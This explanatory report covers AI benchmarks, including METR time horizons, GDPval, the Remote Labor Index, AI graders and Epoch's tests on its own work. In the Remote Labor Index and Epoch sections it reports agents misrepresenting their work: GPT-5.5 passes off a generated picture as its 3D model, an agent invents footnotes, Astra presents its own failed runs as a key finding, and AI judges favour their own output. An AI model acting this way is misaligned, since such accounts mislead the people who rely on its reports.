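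But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, probably because timing people is expensive. Four attempts at a week-long task would take about 160 hours of skilled work, and some would fail. An expert's guess is much cheaper but much less accurate. On METR's older tasks, 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the time people actually took, so if the new estimates are no better, a task listed at 40 hours might take anywhere from 10 to 160. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out when METR combines them, but a tendency to guess too high or too low on all the long tasks would remain.

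### A constant failure rate

A 50% horizon says little about work that has to be right nearly every time. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to connect the two in 2025. In his model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. The chance of finishing without one then falls by half over each further stretch of a fixed length, just as half of a radioactive substance decays in each half-life:

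P = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life, h, is the 50% horizon. The horizon for any success rate P is t = h × log₂(1/P), so an agent with an 8-hour half-life has an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours and a 99% horizon of 7 minutes. METR's curve gives similar figures if its slope, β, is 0.7.

| Success rate | Longest task with a constant failure rate | Longest task on METR's curve with β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
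| 80% | 2.6 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 90% | 73 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds | 31 seconds |

In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is always 1/69 of the 50% horizon. A 69-fold increase takes about six doublings, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents would be 99% reliable on tasks of a given length about 22 months after they first succeeded on half of them.

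The two curves differ more on long tasks. If a task takes ten times as long as the agent's horizon, METR's curve with β = 0.7 gives a 9% chance of success, while a constant failure rate gives 0.1%.

Ord's model fits METR's explanation for why long tasks are hard. METR wrote in 2025 that agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. Ord's model fits less well when an agent can notice and correct its mistakes, because most mistakes no longer cause the whole task to fail.

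Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fits Opus 4.6 poorly. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours under the model, but METR's curve put it at little more than one hour. Part of the difference may come from how METR fits its curve, since some of the alternatives it has tried produce a longer 80% horizon. But none of the alternatives METR gives figures for brings the two horizons as close together as Ord's model requires.

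One explanation is that the failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found strong signs of such differences. In METR's data, 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if an agent's chance of success depended only on task length.

Differences of this kind can turn Ord's curve into METR's. Suppose the tasks' hourly failure rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/h, so low rates are more common than high ones. Averaging exp(−rate × t) over the tasks gives P = 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's curve with β = 0.69. But an agent whose risk of failure fell as it got further into a task could produce the same curve even if all the tasks were equally hard, so the curve alone can't show which explanation is right.

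*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tries to separate these explanations using METR's records of repeated runs, more than 24,000 of them in the January 2026 data. Its conclusions about whether the risk rises or falls during a task depend on assuming that METR's curve has the right shape and that difficulty is distributed the same way among short tasks as among long ones. Ord's model is therefore a useful rule of thumb for how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't justify promising 99% reliability on seven-minute tasks.

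METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks, and that the result would be more sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method. In the worked example, which has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is 35 minutes if the failure rate is constant and 25 minutes on METR's curve with β = 0.7. With β = 0.4, which is close to the slope implied by METR's figures for Opus 4.6, it is less than a minute.

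METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. METR (2026) explains that the 80% figure is not fully independent of the 50% one, since both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve can become shallower, which can even lower the agent's 80% horizon.

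### How much the figure depends on the analysis

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made all the curves too shallow, which raised recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would affect the estimates, mostly on Opus 4.6.

The largest surprise was that failing very easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take people only a few seconds or minutes. These failures would be very improbable on a steep curve, so METR's best fit is shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. To measure this effect, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record was strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.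 Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

A few tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a few machine learning tasks where the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR believes the high scores are genuine.

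Human times are another source of error because people differ so much in speed. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are probably the most exaggerated, which raises the horizons of the best models. METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the times, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to times without error. On average, this suggested that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon should be 25% to 40% lower. METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain.

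Ignoring failed human attempts has the opposite effect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking them into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. For example, if the engineer who gave up after 10 hours would have needed at least that long to finish, the geometric mean for all four people is at least 4.4 hours, not 3.3. In that case, an agent that solves the task has solved a longer one than METR's figure suggests.

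It is unclear how these errors add up. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the new long tasks had an error of that size, a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

The doubling time is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

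Errors that affect only long tasks are more serious. Suppose METR's times were correct for short tasks but double the true length for week-long ones. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 3.3 doublings over a year. One of these would come from the timing error, so the true doubling time would be about five months. The bias could also go the other way. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler could not test, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the results would understate recent progress.

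Even a reliable doubling time for past models doesn't reliably predict future ones. METR found that an exponential trend fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which grows faster than an exponential. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trend shapes to the January 2026 data and found that they matched the past about equally well and gave very different forecasts.

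### When longer does not mean harder

All of this assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item response theory, a statistical method behind many standardised exams, which estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. They estimated how hard each task was for AI, largely from which models had solved it, and compared that with how long it took people.

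The time a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty for AI over the full range of task lengths, but a poor one between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for AI. An increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. When Nguyen and Fithian accounted for this, their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

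The correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4, rather than current ones. Still, it is a reason for caution about the new long tasks, because nobody knows whether tasks keep getting steadily harder for AI as the time they take people increases beyond 30 hours. If week-long tasks are hardly harder for AI than two-day ones, a small improvement would raise horizons sharply, whereas if they are much harder, progress could seem to stall while models were still improving.

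Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The horizons may therefore be a good measure of relative ability at software tasks even where the number of hours is misleading.

Outside software, the time a task takes people is a weaker guide to whether AI can do it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) compared how hard its computer-use tasks were for people and for agents. Agents struggled with 76% of the tasks in the category hardest for people, but also with 44% of those in the easiest. A task that takes a person a few minutes can require reading a crowded screen and responding as it changes, which agents find difficult even in short tasks. METR itself found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video. Human time also does not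 predict which freelance projects AI will fail.

### Whether the tasks resemble paid work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use the chart. Engineers, researchers and businesspeople widely share it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although it mainly covers software tasks.

METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In its defence, METR cites a comparison with benchmarks in other fields, where horizons were longer or shorter but also grew exponentially.

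The critic replied on Transformer that the other benchmarks share the same faults. Many of their figures for how long tasks take people are also guesses, their tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. These faults weaken the comparison's support for METR, but they don't show that the growth isn't real, because training for a test can also improve the skills it requires. Only evidence from real work could show how much of the improvement carries over.

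In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) attempts that comparison with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal, Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on this work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predict.

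The comparison is good evidence that METR's hours don't carry over directly to the daily work of an AI company. The ratios of 33 and 41 are less informative because they rely on horizons inferred from the models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also a fragile statistic for messy work, because some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length.

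Suppose a quarter of all requests are impossible, or so vague that no answer would satisfy the person who made them. The agent from the worked example could then succeed at most 75% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon, though its 50% horizon would still be about 20 hours. An employer would have good reason to worry about the failed quarter, but the missing 80% horizon wouldn't mean that the agent can't handle long tasks.

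### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a 40-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can run alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent runs for a week without finishing anything, the length of the run is not evidence of a long horizon. Many short tasks also don't add up to one long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

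The horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs an agent can do. An agent with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work in any job, even in software. METR's professionals start without knowing the project, so its 8-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in a day. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing work that a program can't grade.

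METR uses people to measure the length of a task but does not compare their success rate with the agent's, so an agent does not necessarily outperform people on every task shorter than its horizon. An agent that succeeds half the time on a 40-hour task might be better than most professionals, if most of them would give up or get it wrong, or it might be much worse. For 29% of the tasks in the January 2026 set, METR had no usable human times, in some cases because too few people had succeeded. To find out who is better, METR would have to publish how often people fail and give them and the agent the same chance to finish.

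## Experts comparing finished work by AI and professionals

Much paid work produces something for a client, such as a report, a floor plan or a short film. Programs can't grade this work reliably but people in the same trade can, so testers give a professional and an AI the same brief and files, then ask judges from that trade to compare the results. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

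A judge can accept a good solution that isn't in any answer key and reject one that meets every stated requirement but looks amateurish. The Remote Labor Index, a test on freelance projects, first tried marking each project against a list of criteria, but dropped this method because some work, especially design, could meet all the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. A direct comparison also provides a human result, which most benchmarks lack, although it is usually one person's single attempt.

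### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to cover as much of the economy's desk work as it could (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The company started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, then chose the digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with each task weighted by its frequency, importance and relevance. GPT-4o decided which tasks were digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

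Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's own finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client from a price list and international standards. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from 220 of them, five for each occupation. These take a professional about seven hours each on average.

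The judges worked in the same occupation as the task's author. They saw the request and the files, then ranked the unlabelled results. Each comparison took more than an hour. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three judges assess each attempt.

The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Judges who recognised AI work might have rated it lower or higher as a result, but Patwardhan and colleagues didn't measure this effect.

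Judges often disagreed. Agreement between them averaged 71%, counting identical verdicts as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a win as one half. Judges who picked winners at random would have scored about 50%. So professionals share a loose standard, and one judge's verdict on a single piece of work is weak evidence.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to inspect its files before submitting them removed all of the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

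*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score was 74% by February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro reached it by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. The best current model would probably score well above 74%, because GPT-5.2 Pro is older than GPT-6 Astra and the Claude Fable models.

### Reading a win-or-tie rate

An AI that was as good as the professionals would have a win-or-tie rate above 50%, because ties count toward the rate. If 14% of comparisons were ties, for example, each side would win 43%, and the AI's win-or-tie rate would be 57%. Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was therefore more than 2.4 points below parity. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above parity, since judges preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the professional's.

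Disagreement between judges also distorts the rate. If some verdicts are nearly random, they pull every model's score towards the middle, so weak models score too high and strong ones too low. The true gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and the professionals may be larger than its score suggests.

GDPval is thus good evidence that AI was producing better work than experienced professionals on most tasks of this kind by early 2026. But its 220 tasks touch only about 14% of the 1,470 occupational tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted in the US government's database, and they leave out anything that requires talking to people, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down.

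### Supplied context and rare disasters

Each GDPval request contains everything the AI needs, and the AI gets one chance to respond. An employee usually has to find out what the boss wants, ask where the figures are and revise a draft after comments. OpenAI tested how much the supplied context helped by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

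People would do worse with vaguer requests too, and OpenAI didn't report how they did on the shortened version. Judges had also rated 89% of the original requests about as clear as real ones. But the AI couldn't ask questions, as a real employee usually can. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for Epoch's employees.

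An average win rate also counts every loss as equal. A report with a clumsy chart and a report that recommends fraud both score zero. OpenAI asked a second group of experts how serious GPT-5's losses were:

- just under half were acceptable but not as good as the professional's work
- about 26% were bad enough to be unusable
- about 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer
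- in about 23%, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was the better of the two

If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, a little under 2% of everything it produced was a catastrophic failure. A company that used a thousand such pieces of work unchecked could expect about 18 catastrophic failures. The experts did not rate the professionals' work for severity, so it is unknown whether people would produce fewer. A model could also win many more comparisons by improving its formatting while producing just as many catastrophic failures.

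The time spent checking for such errors uses up most of the AI's speed advantage. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than a professional at producing a result. But a professional who tries the AI once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough spends, on average:

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the AI's time, R is the reviewing time, H is the time to do the task by hand, and w is the AI's win rate. In OpenAI's data for GPT-5, M was about four and a half minutes, R was 109 minutes, H was 404 minutes, and w was 39%. The total is about 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down.

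With a success rate of 74% and the same reviewing time, the work would go nearly twice as fast. Even an AI that always succeeded would make it only about 3.6 times as fast if someone spent 109 minutes checking each result. The formula understates the AI's benefit because a professional would often fix a flawed draft instead of starting again, but it also leaves out the harm from disastrous errors that the reviewer misses.

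### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI bought past projects from freelancers on the website Upwork and added some from elsewhere online. They kept 240 as tasks, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

The projects include 3D models, architectural drawings, animations, music, games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, plus realistic pictures of it in two kinds of gold. In another, the freelancer must make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care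 company that fits a recorded voiceover.

Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the majority decides. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and is good enough for a "reasonable client" to accept. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The evaluators must not penalise the AI for a minor flaw that the professional's work also has. They know which work is the AI's, so bias is possible, but many of the early failures were obvious. For example, one AI delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

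Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval. The higher agreement could be due to chance, because nearly all the work was failing. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The team's other checks are more convincing. It re-examined every piece of AI work that evaluators had accepted, and two of the researchers checked a random sample of 50 projects and found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. But a sample of 50 can't rule out that evaluators wrongly rejected as much as 5.8% of the AI's work, more than twice the best score at the time.

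### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Manus, the best agent at the benchmark's release in October 2025, completed 2.5% of the projects. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because the projects it completed paid less than average. Across all the agents, nearly half of the work was of poor quality, more than a third was incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. The successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and code for interactive charts.

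Scores have risen quickly since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July 2026 results, in which Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports the figures from Anthropic's comparisons. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

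| Date | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

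The Center first gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, this covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the team had finished. The current figure matches 38 successes out of 240, so the team has probably run the other 22 projects since. According to Scale Labs' official results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, only the 230 unpublished projects count towards the scores, but the other percentages on that page match whole numbers of projects out of 240, not 230.

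The results page gives no margins of error. With 240 projects, the standard error is about one percentage point for a rate of 2.5% and about three for a rate of 41.3%. Fable 5.2's lead over the other models is therefore far too large to be luck, but luck could easily explain the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.2 still fell short on well over half of the projects. The Center showed three examples of Fable 5's work, including the ring and the advertisement, and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished. The ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude.

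### Better scaffolds, a critic and bigger budgets

Part of the rise came from giving the models better tools and more time. In the first tests, agents typically had an hour and at most $30 of computing per project, and used $2.34 on average. By July the Center was running each model in its own company's coding tool, Claude Code or Codex. The models could also operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard, with more than 30 professional programs for 3D modelling, drawing, video and sound. Agents had up to 24 hours, and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one.

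The Center also added a second agent as a critic. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center found that this improved the work, and that spending more improved it further.

The Center did not report testing an old model under the new conditions, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the conditions. More time and software alone were probably not enough, since Brand and Burnham report that the team had already provided both before it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only about 4%. In July, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had the same scaffold and critic, so the better model probably explains most of the difference in their scores. Fable 5 had a higher spending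 limit, $150 per project against $50 for the others, but mainly because it costs more to run.

An agent that spent its full $150 budget on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them would cost about $950 per accepted project, more than the $633 that clients paid a person on average. Actual spending was lower because many runs stopped before the limit. With the same limit and a success rate of 41.3%, the cost would be at most about $363 per accepted project. Neither estimate includes the cost of checking which projects the agent got wrong.

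### Longer projects were not harder

On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate stays about the same or rises slightly as projects take professionals longer. Time horizons rest on the assumption that success falls as human time rises, so they can't summarise these results. Agents can produce in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving game.

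On GDPval, win rates did fall steadily as tasks got longer, probably in part because its tasks are more alike. If most tasks involve research and writing, a longer one mainly adds more of the same work and more chances for error. When tasks range from sound effects to architecture, the type of work affects results more than the amount does.

### Why the two tests disagree

Judges rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a professional's on 71% of GDPval tasks (its win-or-tie rate at its highest reasoning setting) and on 2.5% of Remote Labor Index tasks (its automation rate).

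| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them from their own experience | Freelancers had already done them, mostly for clients |
| Typical product | Document, spreadsheet or slides | 3D model, video, design or audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges | Professionals in the occupation, over an hour per comparison | Trained evaluators, 11 minutes on average |
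| Do judges know which work is the AI's? | Not officially | Yes |
| Question for judges | Which is better? | Is it as good, and would a client accept it? |

The type of work probably explains most of the gap. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, which language models do best. Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of the Remote Labor Index because AI could already do many of those projects. That makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it means the automation rate understates how much of the freelance market AI could handle. The two tests disagree less where they overlap, since reports and charts were among the few things early agents did well on the Remote Labor Index.

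Limited software widened the gap. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktops that the agents used, so the agents worked with less capable substitutes. Some early agents also relied on a separate video generator that often got text wrong. A freelancer would have had the right program and known how to use it. Some of the early failures therefore came from the test's equipment, but an employer who needs a design made in Photoshop still can't get it from an agent that can't use the program.

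The acceptance standard has a less obvious effect. GDPval judges have to rank the two results even if a client would reject both, so an AI can win with unusable work. But they can also prefer the professional's work when the AI's is usable, as they did in nearly half of GPT-5's losses. Neither standard is clearly stricter, so it is hard to attribute a gap of almost 70 points to the difference between them.

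Length is probably the weakest explanation. The freelance projects took people about four times as long on average, but if length were the main problem, agents would have done much better on the shorter ones.

Both tests exclude work that requires talking to a client or a team, so neither rate measures the share of remote work that AI can do. Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. That seems right for employees whose tasks depend on one another, but it is less reassuring for a freelancer who sells self-contained projects such as logos, because those projects make up the whole job.

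### Can an AI do the judging?

With 220 tasks, three attempts at each and three human judges per attempt, a full GDPval test of one model takes 1,980 comparisons of more than an hour each. Both teams therefore tried using an AI as the judge.

OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's most capable models, where accuracy matters most. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own output. The grader was also unsuitable for 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because they required internet access.

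The Center for AI Safety's judge was an agent that opened both pieces of work in the proper programs, inspected them and gave a verdict. The Center set the judge's threshold so that it accepted about the same share of work from four older models as people had, 3.3% overall. The Center then ran the judge on two newer models with the same threshold.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
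|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the judge passed and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 work, even assuming the judge passed everything that people accepted. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates.

According to the Center, judging this work takes the same skills as doing it, so the judge has the same weaknesses as the agents it assesses. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The actual model was a misshapen block without surface detail, which the judge could notice only by opening the 3D file and looking at the geometry. Older models' faults were often visible at a glance, so a threshold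 that worked for them did not show how the judge would handle better-looking work.

The AI critic may have made this worse. The newer models had revised their work until the critic found no more faults, so any that remained would tend to be ones that AI reviewers miss. If so, AI judges will rate agents that check their work with AI critics more highly than clients do.

The judge was much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses an AI judge to rank models in GDPval-AA, its own version of GDPval. Gemini 3 Pro compares the models' work on the public tasks with each other's, not with a professional's, to produce a relative rating. In February 2026, GDPval-AA placed Claude Opus 4.6 well above GPT-5.2. A buyer could use that result to choose between the two models,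 but it can't show whether either is better than a person.

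## AI tried on an organisation's own work

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the brief contains everything the AI needs. An organisation can test AI in the context of a real job, such as earlier reports and a house style, by giving it tasks that staff already do and checking whether the results meet the standard set for their work.

When an organisation tries AI on its own work, the judges know what the work is for, so they can tell when a technically correct chart makes the wrong point. But marking takes staff time, which keeps the number of tasks small, and the results come from a single workplace. Judges may also mistake an unfamiliar approach for a bad one, and people marking an AI's attempt at their own job may not want it to succeed.

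### One researcher's three tasks

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small trial from February 2026 in which Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over three pieces of his own work to AI agents. He judged the results by whether he would use them. He spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, so someone with more time could probably have got better work from the agents.

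The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty adjustable parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the original model's. A visitor who didn't know the original could easily have missed this.

For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about the results of a forecasting survey. Its first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback, because his colleagues comment on his drafts too. Claude added the graphs but made new mistakes, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

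The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

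The trial used models that are now old and covered only three tasks, but it shows that an agent can fail at a job its owner considers grunt work.

### Eleven tasks and six models

Epoch has since expanded the trial into the Epoch Automation Reports, a collection of tasks that its staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff marked the results by hand against a rubric, using the criteria they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI.

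*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65% on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the models' work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

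In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce (the token budget), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

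Astra's mistake is the more worrying of the two. Anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, but a false finding can look just like a true one, and a reviewer might have to check the run records to find the error.

Epoch removed a simpler chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 did it well enough. The model produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. If Epoch drops each task that a model learns to do, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The October result therefore doesn't mean that AI can't do any of Epoch's work to an acceptable standard.

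### Partial credit and acceptable work

The criteria differ in difficulty, and a model can earn most of its marks on the easy ones, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. Hong and colleagues found, for example, that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out.

Acceptable work also has to meet all the criteria at once. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and an AI has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

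| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

In this example, a rise from 65% to 82% produces hardly any more acceptable work, while a rise from 95% to 99% more than doubles it. But real criteria are not independent. A model could always meet the same 19 criteria and always fail the twentieth, scoring 95% without ever producing acceptable work. The table therefore can't show when Epoch will be able to automate a task.

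Similar scores can mean different things on different tests. The best agent on *Agents' Last Exam* scored only about 12 points higher than Epoch's two leaders, but it fully completed nearly half of its tasks, while they did not fully complete any of theirs.

Work that isn't acceptable can still save time, depending on what is wrong with it. Two drafts could both score 65% but save different amounts of time. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours by hand, and checking the AI's draft takes one. If the draft only needs better formatting and a few sources, the employee might fix it in two hours and save seven. If the AI set up an experiment wrongly, the employee might need eight hours to run and analyse it again, which would save only one.

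People's first drafts often need revision too, and Hong and colleagues do not report how employees' first drafts would score on the same rubrics. Their results are good evidence that the models' work wasn't ready to use, but not that it was worse than a typical employee's first draft.

### A 17-point gap between two similar models

In November 2026, Hong reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

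The gap is probably too large to be chance, though a test this small leaves some doubt. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, less than half of the 17-point lead. The lead may still be specific to Epoch, since another organisation might care more about something that Astra does well.

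The October results also suggest that Epoch's index understates how well the Fable models do this kind of work. Fable 5.1 was then three points behind GPT-6 Astra on the index but level with it on Epoch's tasks. An organisation choosing between two models with similar benchmark scores therefore has good reason to try both on its own work.

Two Claude models succeeded at one task, analysing a data centre, at the level Epoch expects from a contractor, though not at the level it expects from an employee. The contractor standard is more relevant for a company that would otherwise pay a contractor for such an analysis.

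On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder to improve an agent's work by asking the agent to review it. This fits the Center for AI Safety's experience with an AI judge that accepted too many freelance projects.

### Designing tests and rating arguments

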